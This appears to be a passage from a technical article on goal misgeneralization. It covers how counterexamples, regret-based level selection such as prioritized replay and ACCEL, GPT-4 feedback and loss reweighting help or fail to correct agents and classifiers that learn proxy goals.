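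Here the intended objective is to ask only for what is missing, and the proxy is to ask at least one question. An example with no unknowns and an immediate answer would separate the two. Adding examples with two or three unknowns would not, however varied the numbers were.

### Correcting an agent without knowing the proxy

These corrections depended on knowledge that a developer may not have. Langosco and colleagues built their training levels around a particular proxy, so they knew which object to move. Most of Shah and colleagues' examples were also built deliberately, although the partner-following agent arose unplanned in earlier work. The games also supplied a correct reward wherever the coin or cheese was. The agents were small, and one of Langosco's training runs took about 30 hours on a single graphics processor. A larger model may need a larger or smaller share of counterexamples.

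Nait El Barj and Sautory tried to relax two of these conditions by using a language model to look for the proxy and then judge the agent's behaviour. They tested this on the maze with the cheese in an upper right region, using GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's leading models.

The researchers trained an agent for 50 million steps, then paused training. They gave GPT-4 text descriptions of the mazes and the agent's paths, and asked in which settings the agent might fail to reach the cheese. In 80% of the queries, GPT-4's responses identified that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable. The researchers then made new mazes with the cheese placed anywhere, recorded 158 of the agent's runs, and formed 1,800 pairs from them. They used GPT-4 to compare the runs in each pair and choose the better one. It tended to favour the second run, so they queried each pair in both orders and averaged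 the answers.

From these judgements they trained a reward model, a network that predicts which of two runs GPT-4 would prefer. It gives each step of a run a score. If the scores add up to $S_1$ for one run and $S_2$ for the other, the predicted probability of preferring run 1 is

$$\hat P(1\succ 2)=\frac{e^{S_1}}{e^{S_1}+e^{S_2}}.$$

Training then resumed for another 25 million steps on the original mazes, with the reward model replacing the game's own reward. The agent never trained on the new mazes, which influenced it only through the reward model. That model could penalise the agent for heading to the corner when the cheese lay elsewhere in the region.

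Agents trained with this method earned more reward in the test mazes than agents trained on the ordinary reward for seven of the ten region sizes, and about as much for the other three. The gain was largest at size 4. There was no gain at size 1, because the cheese was always in the corner of the agent's training mazes, so no reward could favour one goal over the other. The reward model was trained on mazes that separated the two goals, but the agent had to encounter some such mazes too.

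Mixing the learned and original rewards equally brought no improvement in regions smaller than size 4. According to Nait El Barj and Sautory, the learned penalties were too rare and too mild to outweigh the game's reward for reaching the cheese.

GPT-4's 80% success rate at naming the proxy is less impressive than it looks. One of its answers listed eight possible weaknesses, including the location of the cheese, larger mazes, moving walls, new starting points and false cheeses. The researchers already knew that the cheese's location was the problem, so they pursued only that one. A developer who didn't know this would have had to build and test levels for all eight.

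GPT-4's judgements were also unreliable. When Nait El Barj and Sautory showed it 100 paths, half of which reached the cheese, it correctly said whether the mouse had arrived 77% of the time, against 50% for guessing. It solved only 10% of the mazes itself, and those it solved needed at most three moves. They find it encouraging that GPT-4 judged paths better than it solved mazes, since a supervisor may be able to judge a task it can't perform. But the learned reward inherits the supervisor's mistakes, so the method no longer guarantees a correct reward on the counterexamples.

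They acknowledge that a simpler remedy would have been to keep training on the new mazes with the game's own reward, but they wanted a method for cases where that reward is unavailable or the training levels cannot change. Their experiment therefore does not show whether GPT-4's feedback works as well as ordinary counterexamples when both are available.

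## How rare can counterexamples be, and can training seek them out?

Langosco and colleagues corrected the CoinRun agent by placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels, the smallest nonzero share they tried. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested shares as low as 0.001% in mazes modelled on the same games. They also tested whether a program can find rare counterexamples during training and use them more often, without anyone specifying the proxy.

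Let α be the share of training levels that are counterexamples, and suppose that an agent's return, the discounted reward it collects in a level, always lies between 0 and 1. Training seldom finds the best possible agent, so assume it stops once the average return is within 0.02 of the optimum. If α is 1%, an agent that always follows the proxy does as well as possible on 99% of levels and loses at most 1 on each of the rest. Its average return is at most 0.01 below the optimum, so training can stop with this agent. But if 90% of the levels it meets after training are counterexamples, its average return could be as much as 0.9 below the optimum.

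Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that for any tolerance ε of at least α, there is a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that ordinary training would accept but that, in deployment, pursues the proxy as well as possible and falls short on the intended objective by more than βC. Here β is the share of counterexamples in deployment, and C is the minimum shortfall that makes a level a counterexample. The theorem shows only that training could end with such a policy. Whether it does depends on inductive bias, which the theorem doesn't cover.

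Above the threshold, the risk falls gradually as α increases. The average return lost on counterexamples can be at most ε/α, because a larger loss on those levels alone would exceed the tolerance. With ε = 0.02, the limit is 0.5 when α is 4% and 0.2 when α is 10%.

A designer who could identify the counterexamples could give them more weight. A weight of 10 would raise their effective share from 1% to about 9%. Selecting levels by regret can have a similar effect without labels.

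### Regret and the adversary

An agent's regret in a level is the best return that any policy could earn there minus the return that the agent earns:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta).$$

Here π is the agent's policy, θ is the level and V is the expected return. Suppose going straight to the cheese earns 0.98 after discounting. An agent that goes to an empty corner and stays there earns nothing, so its regret is 0.98.

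Minimax regret training aims to find the policy whose highest regret on any possible level is as low as possible. In practice, a program called the adversary searches for levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on them. At first these may just be difficult mazes, since an agent that navigates badly has high regret there too. Once the agent can navigate, its regret is highest on levels where it goes to the wrong place, so the adversary keeps selecting counterexamples as long as the agent follows the proxy.

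In theory, this removes the threshold. Write Λ for a distribution of levels and G(π;Λ) for the agent's average regret on it. If training brings the agent's worst-case regret within ε of the lowest achievable value, then

$$G(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{deploy}})\;\le\;\max_{\Lambda}G(\pi;\Lambda)\;\le\;\min_{\pi'}\max_{\Lambda}G(\pi';\Lambda)+\varepsilon\;=\;\varepsilon.$$

The first step holds because the adversary could have chosen the deployment distribution. The second restates the assumption about training. The last holds because an agent that sees the whole level could, in principle, act optimally in every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. The argument doesn't depend on the share α. With a tolerance of 0.02, an agent that ignores the cheese and has a regret of 0.98 can't count as trained, however rare the levels where it does so badly were to begin with.

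Abdel Sadek and colleagues also covered imperfect adversaries. If the adversary's levels have regret up to η below the maximum, the bound becomes ε + η. They also proved a converse, that any policy within ε of the best return under every possible distribution of levels is an approximate minimax regret policy.

An adversary that selected the levels where the agent earns the least would favour mazes where walls block off the cheese, which teach the agent nothing. Selecting for high regret avoids this. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains that even the best policy fails in an unsolvable level, so regret there is zero, as it is in a level the agent has already mastered. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues had the adversary select for low return instead, unsolvable mazes made up about 80% of its collection under most training mixtures, and the agents then performed badly even on ordinary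 levels.

The guarantee weakens when the agent can't see everything that matters in a level. Suppose cheese lies behind one of two identical doors, and opening the wrong one ends the game. The agent can only guess, so its average regret is about 0.5 whatever it learns. The adversary may then keep selecting levels like this one, so training doesn't correct a proxy that causes a regret of 0.4 on other levels. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, showed that learning can stagnate this way and introduced a method that continues to improve the agent on other levels. The problem could matter in a game like CoinRun, where the picture shows only part of the level, but not in mazes that the agent can see in full.

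### Three ways of selecting levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary sampling, known as domain randomization, with two methods based on regret. Ordinary sampling repeatedly draws a fresh batch of levels from the training distribution and trains the agent on them, so counterexamples appear at the rate α throughout training.

Prioritized level replay adds a buffer, which holds 4,096 levels in these experiments. In about two cycles out of three, the program draws new levels from the training distribution and lets the agent play them without learning. It estimates the agent's regret in each level and keeps the levels with the highest estimates. In the remaining cycles, it draws levels from the buffer, trains the agent on them and updates their estimates. The agent can therefore train many times on a counterexample that ordinary sampling would use once.

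In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) stopped training the agent on new, random levels, which an earlier version of replay had used alongside levels selected for high regret. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a share p of training uses the selected levels. They proved that, once agent and adversary reach equilibrium, the agent's worst-case regret can exceed the lowest achievable value by at most 2(1 − p). If p is one half, the bound is 1, which rules out nothing. Training only on selected levels makes the bound zero, and in their maze and car-racing tests the agents generalised better despite learning from less data. When counterexamples are rare, the proxy would work on nearly all the random levels.

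The third method, ACCEL, also edits levels. After each round of training on levels from the buffer, it copies each level and makes 12 small random changes to the copy, such as adding a wall, removing one or moving the agent's starting point. It then estimates the agent's regret in the copies and keeps those with the highest estimates. In the main experiments, the edits never moved the cheese, so ACCEL could make more counterexamples by editing copies of those it had found, but not by editing ordinary levels.

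Both methods need to estimate regret, which is hard because the best possible return is usually unknown. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used two estimators. The max-latest estimator takes the highest return the agent has earned in a level and subtracts its current average return there. If the agent once wandered to the cheese for a return of 0.95 but now ignores it, the estimate is 0.95. If it has never reached the cheese, the estimate is zero, the same as for an unsolvable level.

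The oracle-latest estimator replaces the highest past return with the true maximum. In the cheese mazes, a standard algorithm computes the maximum from the shortest path. In a maze with keys and chests, the researchers' program had to compare 21,600 possible orders of collecting them. Few real tasks allow such a calculation, so this estimator mainly shows what better estimates could achieve.

### How rare was too rare?

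The researchers built three environments on a 13-by-13 grid. The last column gives the approximate share of counterexamples at which ordinary sampling stopped producing agents that followed the proxy.

| Environment | Intended objective | Proxy | Ordinary training level | Counterexample level | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Go to the top left corner | Cheese in that corner | Cheese anywhere | 10% |
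| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish placed separately | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps in the cheese mazes and 400 million in keys and chests. They varied α from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, then tested each agent on 256 counterexample levels. The agents that failed on these levels scored highly on the proxy there and still did well on ordinary levels, so their failure counts as goal misgeneralization.

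Selecting by regret generally lowered the share of counterexamples needed. In the cheese-in-the-corner maze, every regret-based method worked at 1%, and some worked at lower shares. ACCEL with the oracle estimator remained robust in all three environments at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%.

The experiments ran 256 mazes in parallel, in cycles of 32,768 steps. If each cycle used 256 new levels, 200 million steps of ordinary sampling covered about 1.6 million levels. At a rate of 0.001%, about 16 of them would be counterexamples, and ordinary sampling would have used each one in only one cycle. ACCEL draws about as many new levels, but it could train on the counterexamples repeatedly and make edited copies of them.

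Even so, correction was often incomplete. The researchers kept one maze layout fixed and moved the cheese to every open square, testing one agent from each training setup. They found blind spots, which were cheese positions that an agent failed to reach even though it reached others.

Regret-based training also took up to twice as long, about 80 minutes instead of 40 in the cheese mazes, because it had to play extra levels to assess them. To see whether more training would help ordinary sampling as much, Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended it to 1.5 billion steps in the cheese-on-a-dish maze. At a share of 0.1%, the agents gradually stopped following the dish. At lower shares, they improved less and still did worse than most regret-based agents trained for only 200 million steps, so the extra computing time does not explain the advantage.

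The thresholds also depend on how the agent sees the maze. It receives a stack of true-or-false grids, such as one for the walls and one for its own position. In the cheese-on-a-dish maze, the researchers showed the cheese in one grid but repeated the dish in six, to make the proxy easier to learn. When the dish had only one grid, even ordinary sampling was fairly robust at small shares. Repeating the dish made ordinary sampling much more vulnerable but had little effect on the regret-based methods. The 1% and 10% figures are therefore specific to these mazes and agents, and are a poor guide to the share another system would need.

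Another experiment bears on the earlier suggestion that the maze agents failed because the cheese was always in one region. The researchers restricted the cheese in counterexample levels to a region around the corner, then tested agents with the cheese anywhere. Agents trained with ordinary sampling did badly whatever the size of the region. The regret-based methods increased the share of these counterexamples, and in some cases that was enough for agents to find cheese outside the region too. Counterexamples evidently don't always need to cover every cheese position, at least when they appear often.

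### Why training length matters

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, explain how an agent can follow a proxy even when counterexamples are common. They removed the inner walls from the cheese-in-the-corner maze, which left few enough possible situations to compute regret exactly. In one run, the cheese position was random in 60% of training levels. The agent first moved up or left at random, wherever the cheese was. It then headed for the corner, picking up the cheese if it lay on a suitable route, and only later went straight to the cheese. It spent a long time at each stage and changed quickly between them, so stopping training during the second stage would have produced a corner-seeking agent.

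Their mathematical theory describes an idealised learner that trades regret against complexity. After n episodes, it favours the policy with the lowest value of

$$nG+\lambda\log n,$$

where G is the policy's regret and λ measures its complexity. A simple policy with regret G₁ and complexity λ₁ gives way to a better but more complex one, with G₂ and λ₂, at roughly the number of episodes n* for which

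$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*}=\frac{\lambda_2-\lambda_1}{G_1-G_2}.$$

The corner-seeking policy loses reward only in counterexample levels, so its regret is proportional to α. If counterexamples become ten times rarer and nothing else changes, the idealised learner needs slightly more than ten times as many episodes to stop seeking the corner. This fits the dish maze results, where agents improved slowly with longer training, though they eventually gained little from more of it.

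Elliott and colleagues estimated complexity in 25 agents, and the estimates averaged about 28, 126 and 329 in the three stages, which supports the idea that agents move from simple policies to complex ones. They have not established how closely ordinary gradient training follows the idealised learner, so developers can't yet use the formula to decide when to stop.

The theory also suggests using weights to change which policy training favours, as well as how badly the proxy scores. *Patterning* (2026) proposes measuring how individual training samples affect the complexity of the corner policy and the cheese policy, then reweighting the samples accordingly. This proposal for goal misgeneralization has not been tested on agents.

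### When the regret estimate is wrong

Selecting levels by regret worked poorly in the keys-and-chests environment when regret was estimated with the max-latest estimator. The adversary did not favour counterexamples, and ACCEL did worse than ordinary sampling.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues attribute this to biased estimates. Counterexample levels contain only three chests, so an agent rarely earns a high return in them by chance. Suppose the best possible return is 2.9, but the agent's best so far is 1.9 and it now averages 1.8. Its true regret is 1.1, while the max-latest estimate is 0.1. The adversary would pass over this level for one with ten chests, where a lucky run has produced a larger estimate. ACCEL makes the problem worse by copying levels, which fills the buffer with variants of the wrong ones. Prioritized replay was less affected, and ACCEL with the oracle estimator did well in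 the same environment.

Estimating regret has remained a problem in work on selecting training levels. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) reports that existing estimates fail to identify the most difficult levels, and proposes a new one that consistently improved performance. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites earlier criticism that regret estimates become noisy when rewards are sparse and then correlate poorly with success rates. A rare counterexample can easily have this problem, because an agent that follows the proxy may never collect the reward there.

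Some researchers have moved away from regret for these reasons. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects levels by learnability, defined as p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. This score peaks at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. It may suit an agent that is still learning a skill, but if the agent has firmly learned a proxy, counterexamples could score too low to be selected. If the agent succeeds in 2% of counterexamples, their learnability is about 0.02, and if it never succeeds, the score is zero. True regret would be high in both cases. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think learnability might still reduce goal misgeneralization where it favours counterexamples, but they did not test this.

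### Can the adversary reach the counterexamples?

When α is zero, prioritized replay has no counterexamples to select, and the main version of ACCEL can't create any because its edits don't move the cheese. The second theorem's guarantee still holds in theory, because it assumes an adversary that can choose any level. In practice, the adversary can choose only levels that the training distribution or the edits can produce.

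Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this limit with three other kinds of edit. The first placed the cheese at random with probability α and in the corner otherwise, so the edited copies contained no more counterexamples than the original distribution. It worked less well than copying levels without moving the cheese. The second mixed these two approaches and usually gave results in between. The third always moved the cheese to a random square, and the adversary filled its buffer with counterexamples even when α was zero.

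Moving the cheese succeeded where resampling could not because it added new counterexamples. The designers had to allow edits to change the cheese's position, but they did not have to know that the agent would learn to seek the corner, since the adversary could detect this from the agent's regret.

A simulator with many adjustable features makes this condition easier to meet, and programs that write new environments may also help. *SPADE* (2026), for example, uses a hint-based form of regret to guide the generation of executable training environments. Neither helps when a feature varies in use but can't be varied in any available environment. If the proxy and the intended objective agree on every accessible level, Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest other approaches, such as having the agent ask an expert for help in unfamiliar situations.

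Like reweighting, selecting levels by regret requires a correct reward in the counterexamples, but an error could do more harm than it would under ordinary sampling. Suppose a few rare levels mistakenly give 5 points for pushing against a wall. An agent that goes to the cheese for 1 point has high regret in those levels. Once the regret estimate reflected the larger reward, the adversary would select them repeatedly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose that future methods treat the intended objective as uncertain in rare levels and look for ways to encourage safe behaviour there anyway.

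## Why do importance weights lose their effect in large networks?

In a large network, importance weights may make little difference by the end of training. They change only how much each case counts, whereas selecting levels by regret changes which cases the agent trains on.

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2019), Byrd and Lipton trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each. They varied the ratio of the class weights from 256:1 to 1:256 by reducing the weight of one class. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test photographs the networks labelled as dogs. The effect then faded, and after 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) the share labelled as dogs had no clear relation to the weights.

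The networks also gave similar answers to individual photographs. On an average test photograph, 82% of 17 models trained with different importance weights agreed, compared with 78% of networks trained with the same importance weights but different random seeds. The first figure is slightly inflated because each model's answer was a majority vote of nine networks. Still, changing the importance weights by a factor of thousands evidently mattered no more than changing the random seed.

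Byrd and Lipton found the same pattern when they fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. It also held when they mislabeled 5% of the cat and dog photographs. Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated the image experiment on a smaller scale, and the weights had lost their effect by about epoch 230.

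### Copies do not move the boundary

Suppose a classifier gives each photograph a score, positive for a waterbird and negative for a landbird. Let m be the score if the bird is a waterbird and minus the score if it is a landbird, so the classifier is right when m is above zero. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is then log(1 + e^(−m)), which is close to e^(−m) when m is large and never reaches zero. A classifier that gets every training case right can therefore still lower its loss by making all its scores larger in magnitude, so its parameters keep growing.

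As the scores grow, the cases with the smallest m come to dominate the loss. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that a linear classifier's boundary therefore approaches the maximum-margin boundary, which lies as far as possible from the nearest training cases. The result requires separable data, meaning that some linear classifier gets every training case right.

*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2022) argues that weights cannot change this outcome. A weight of 25 has the same effect on the loss as 25 copies of the case. The copies all lie at the same point, so they don't move the maximum-margin boundary, which depends only on where the nearest cases are.

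An example with two photographs shows how slowly this happens. Describe each photograph by two measurements. Photograph A is a waterbird at (1, 0) with a weight of 1, and photograph B is a landbird at (0, −1) with a weight of 25. The classifier's score is θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, so m is θ₁ for A and θ₂ for B. Using e^(−m) as the loss, the weighted total is e^(−θ₁) + 25e^(−θ₂). If both parameters start at zero and follow the gradient continuously for a time t, then

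$$\theta_1(t)=\log(1+t),\qquad \theta_2(t)=\log(1+25t).$$

| Training time t | m for A | m for B | Distance from A to boundary | Distance from B to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.21 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 7.8 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 17.0 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| No limit | Grows without limit | Grows without limit | 0.71 | 0.71 |

With equal weights, both distances would be 0.71 from the start. The weight pushes the boundary away from B early on, but B's lead in m never exceeds log 25, or about 3.2, because multiplying the loss by 25 is the same as subtracting 3.2 from m: 25e^(−m) equals e^(−(m − 3.2)). As both values of m grow, a fixed difference of 3.2 matters less.

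Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved a general version for linear classifiers in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. On separable data, the classifier's distance from the maximum-margin direction is at most a constant divided by log t, for any weights within fixed limits. The weights affect the constant, so training approaches that direction faster if the largest weights fall on the cases nearest the boundary. For a class of neural networks, they proved that the smallest margin approaches the largest achievable one whatever the weights, provided the penalty on large parameters is close to zero. When the data are not separable, the classifier must get some cases wrong, and the weights permanently affect which ones.

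*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extended the argument to weights that change during training, as in Group DRO, and to squared error, a loss that can reach zero with finite parameters.

Suppose a linear model has two parameters, both starting at zero, and one training case with input (1, 2) and target 5. Every gradient step adds some multiple of (1, 2) to the parameters. The only multiple of (1, 2) that gives the right output is (1, 2) itself, since 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. An importance weight changes the length of the steps but not the parameters they lead to. The same holds for many training cases if there are more parameters than cases and no input is a linear combination of the others.

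Zhai and colleagues proved that very wide networks behave almost the same way, because training changes each parameter so little that a linear model approximates the network well. They acknowledge that results for such networks may not apply to ordinary ones, whose internal features change much more during training.

These theorems require every weight to stay above zero. Discarding a case sets its weight to zero, so the model no longer has to fit it, and the boundary can move. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, removing some of the cat or dog photographs changed the networks' predictions, and weighting the remaining photographs to compensate did not change them back.

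### Memorising the exceptions

Even if every set of importance weights leads to the same solution, that solution might be the intended one, depending on what the network has to memorise.

In the example with 1,000 bird photographs, the background classifier gets 20 wrong and the bird classifier gets 50 wrong. A large enough network can follow either rule and memorise the exceptions, using details peculiar to each photograph. Its training loss is then almost zero whatever the weights are. If training favours solutions with less memorisation, the network will learn the background, because that leaves only 20 photographs to memorise instead of 50. The memorised details don't help with a new photograph of a waterbird on land, so the network will call the bird a landbird.

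Sagawa and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2020 after training models of different sizes with weights that gave every group equal influence. For CelebA, they varied the width of a neural network from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds and a synthetic dataset, they varied the number of random features in a simpler classifier. The table shows the test error on the worst-performing group.

| Dataset | Best small model | Large models with zero training error |
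|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |
| Synthetic data | 28.5% | About 55% |

The best small models did not fit all their training data. On CelebA, the narrowest network misclassified 12.4% of its worst training group. The large models fitted every counterexample in training and had lower average test error, but they failed on new counterexamples. Without weights, models of every size did badly on the worst group, so the weights helped the small models.

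On the synthetic data, large models did worse than small ones on the worst group only when the proxy agreed with the label often enough and the intended feature was sufficiently noisier than the proxy. In the main experiment, the proxy agreed with the label in 90% of cases. When the researchers lowered this to 50%, large models did better on the worst group than small ones. The noise in the intended feature had 100 times the variance of the noise in the proxy in the main experiment, so a model that used the intended feature had many more exceptions to memorise than one that used the proxy.

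Sagawa and colleagues made the argument precise for a linear model whose inputs include many columns of pure noise, which it can use to memorise individual cases. Among all the solutions that fit every case by a set margin, the maximum-margin solution has the smallest parameters, and each memorised case makes the parameters larger. If n is the number of training cases and k the number of counterexamples, the squared size of the parameters satisfies

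$$\|w_{\text{proxy}}\|^2\le a+b\,k,\qquad \|w_{\text{intended}}\|^2\ge c\,n,$$

where a, b and c are constants that depend on the noise. The first bound is for a suitable solution that ignores the intended feature, and the second is for any solution that ignores the proxy. When k is small enough compared with n, using the proxy takes smaller parameters. Under their conditions, which include at most about one counterexample per 2,000 cases, a large enough model has a worst-group error of at least two thirds. A weighted model without the noise columns can stay below one quarter.

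*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar experiment, which turns memorisation on and off by including or omitting columns of noise. The proxy was right in 90% of training cases and was easier to learn than the intended feature. Without the noise columns, the model first learned the proxy, then moved to the intended feature to fit the remaining 10%. With them, it memorised those cases and kept using the proxy. The experiment used no importance weights, so a model that cannot memorise may switch to the intended feature without them, given enough training.

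There is also some evidence of this inside trained networks. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traced the fitting of minority examples to a small set of neurons that strongly affected training performance on those examples but had little effect on the majority.

Discarding majority cases changes how much a network has to memorise under each rule. In the balanced subset of 40 bird photographs, classifying by the background gets 20 wrong, while classifying by the bird gets about 2 wrong. Sagawa and colleagues tested this on CelebA by keeping 3.4% of the training portraits. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on all the data with importance weights. The two had almost the same average error, about 11%. The Waterbirds subset was also under 5% of the data,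 and larger models again did better on the worst group.

### Limiting how far training goes

Weights keep some effect if training stops before the scores become very large, or if a penalty keeps the scores small. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, which penalises parameters in proportion to their squared size, restored some of the effect of the weights. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not, probably because it doesn't stop the parameters from growing. In a residual network, weights still had some effect after 1,000 epochs with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, but not without it, and Byrd and Lipton could not say exactly why.

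The trouble with L2 regularisation is that the same weight has different effects at different penalty strengths. In the example with photographs A and B, add the penalty (λ/2)(θ₁² + θ₂²). The loss is then lowest where

$$\theta_1e^{\theta_1}=\frac{1}{\lambda},\qquad \theta_2e^{\theta_2}=\frac{25}{\lambda}.$$

With λ = 1, B ends up about 4.2 times as far from the boundary as A. With λ = 0.001, the ratio is only about 1.5, although the weight is still 25. A designer who calculated the correct importance weight would still have to find the right λ by trial and error.

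A weak penalty may also have no effect. Zhai and colleagues proved that if a very wide network trained with a penalty still gets its training loss close to zero, its predictions stay close to those of a network given ordinary training without a penalty. The penalty has to be strong enough to noticeably raise the training loss.

Early stopping ends training while the importance weights still have an effect. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without importance weights, the network learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40, common from rare digits by step 150, and the rare digits from each other at step 183. With them, it learned all these distinctions more evenly by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, the time needed to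 learn a distinction is inversely proportional to how strongly it shows up in the labels, which depends on the number of examples. The right importance weights make these times roughly equal but don't change the end point of training.

Early stopping has also helped on CelebA, a set of portraits whose groups differ in their relation to a proxy, whereas the digits differed only in how common they were. Wang and colleagues trained networks on 2% of the portraits and tested them on equal numbers from each group. With weighted cross-entropy, the networks reached 79.3% accuracy when trained past the point of fitting every training case, and 84.9% when the researchers used the version that did best on validation data. Choosing that version requires held-out counterexamples, or at least weights for the held-out cases. Zhai and colleagues doubt that early stopping is a general solution, because other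 researchers found that reweighting methods still brought no significant gain in most real applications.

Retraining only a model's last layer also limits what it can memorise. This can leave fewer trainable parameters than training cases, which is the setting in which *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies loss weights.

### Changing the loss

Weighting an example's cross-entropy loss is equivalent to shifting its margin m by a fixed amount, which becomes negligible as m grows. Some other losses avoid this by making the difference between groups grow with the scores.

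*Importance Tempering* (Lu, Izzo and colleagues, 2022) multiplies the score inside the loss by a factor for each group, instead of multiplying the loss itself. For B, the loss e^(−m) becomes e^(−cm). If c is 1/5, B needs a score five times as large as A's to reach the same loss, however long training continues, so B ends up five times as far from the boundary. For classes of unequal size, in their theory, c should be proportional to the square root of the number of cases in the class, so a class with 1/25 as many cases as another would have a factor one fifth as large.

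This also means that a model relying on the proxy needs larger parameters, because it has to memorise each counterexample with a larger margin. Relying on the intended feature may then take smaller parameters, even if that feature has more exceptions. Lu and colleagues proved that a suitable factor exists in a version of the linear example with noise columns. But the factor depends on how noisy and how easy to learn each feature is, so the designer has to tune it by hand.

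Without strong L2 regularisation, tempering raised worst-group accuracy from 82.1% with ordinary weights to 89.1% on CelebA, and from 64.8% to 75.9% on MultiNLI, where negation words are the proxy. Training without weights reached 41.1% on CelebA and 65.7% on MultiNLI, so ordinary weights helped greatly on CelebA but not on MultiNLI. When network width was varied on CelebA, worst-group accuracy was highest at width 20 with ordinary weights and at width 100 with tempering. Those results used the best epoch on validation data, so early stopping also contributed to the results with weights.

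Wang and colleagues kept the weights and replaced cross-entropy with a loss that falls more slowly. Above a threshold β, their polynomially tailed loss is

$$\ell(m)=\frac{1}{[m-(\beta-1)]^{\alpha}},$$

where α is a positive number set by the designer. With α and β both equal to 1, this is 1/m. Multiplying 1/m by 25 gives the same value as dividing m by 25, so the weight no longer amounts to a fixed shift.

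They proved that on separable data, a linear classifier then approaches the direction

$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_{\|\theta\|=1}\sum_i\frac{w_i}{m_i(\theta)^{\alpha}},\qquad m_i(\theta)>0\text{ for every }i,$$

where wᵢ is the weight of case i. Unlike the maximum-margin direction, this one depends on the weights. For photographs A and B with α = 1, it minimises 1/θ₁ + 25/θ₂, which makes θ₂ larger than θ₁ by a factor of ∛25, or about 2.9. To make the factor 25, the weight would have to be 25³, or 15,625.

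The same cube root appears in the paper's result on unequal classes. If one class has τ times as many cases as the other, the usual importance weight for the rare class is τ, but the paper's guarantee of low test error requires a weight between τ³/2 and 2τ³. In the same setting, the maximum-margin classifier has an error of at least one eighth when the imbalance is severe. The usual weight gives an unbiased estimate of the target loss for a fixed model, but training with a much larger weight produces a better model.

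They then trained neural networks until the networks fitted every training case. One task was telling cats from dogs, with ten times as many cats as dogs in the training data. The other used the 2% sample of CelebA, whose smallest group had 33 portraits. The table gives test accuracies in per cent. The polynomial loss used tuned settings, including weights raised to the power 3 for the animals and 2.5 for the portraits.

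| Training method | Cats and dogs | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 60.5 | 79.6 | 43.1 |
| Weighted cross-entropy | 57.8 | 79.3 | 43.1 |
| Weighted polynomial loss | 67.3 | 82.4 | 53.3 |
| Cross-entropy after discarding cases | 58.5 | 82.3 | 72.1 |

The polynomial loss beat weighted cross-entropy by more than 9 points on the cats and dogs. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy by 10 points, but discarding data still did far better. Discarding left only 132 portraits, and its results varied widely between runs.

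Group DRO with cross-entropy also reached 60.4% on the worst group, even though these networks fitted every training case. The theory of Zhai and colleagues predicts no lasting gain over ordinary training, but it describes very wide networks after unlimited training, and these networks had limited width and training time.

Bayat and colleagues instead try to detect the memorisation. For each training case, they obtain a prediction from a model that did not train on it, then adjust the score so that cases with wrong predictions have a higher loss. This gave a worst-group accuracy of 90.5% on CelebA, against 47.2% for ordinary training. The adjustment is a fixed shift in the scores, so its effect would probably fade, as the effect of weights does, if training continued long enough. The researchers used validation accuracy to decide when to stop training, which may account for part of the gain.

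### What if the training data never repeat?

All these results concern models that see the same cases many times and reach nearly zero loss on them. Training often stops well before that point. Developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, its predictions took more than 100 epochs to settle under the most extreme weights, so the weights would still have had a visible effect after three or four.

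Fine-tuning in a single pass should preserve the effect even better, though this is an inference from the mechanism, not a result of these experiments. A network that sees each counterexample once gains nothing from memorising it, because the next one has different details. If the network relies on the proxy, it keeps getting new counterexamples wrong, and a larger weight increases the loss from each mistake. This holds only if the counterexamples really are new. Memorising would become useful again if the dataset contained many near-duplicates or repeated a small set of counterexamples to balance the data.

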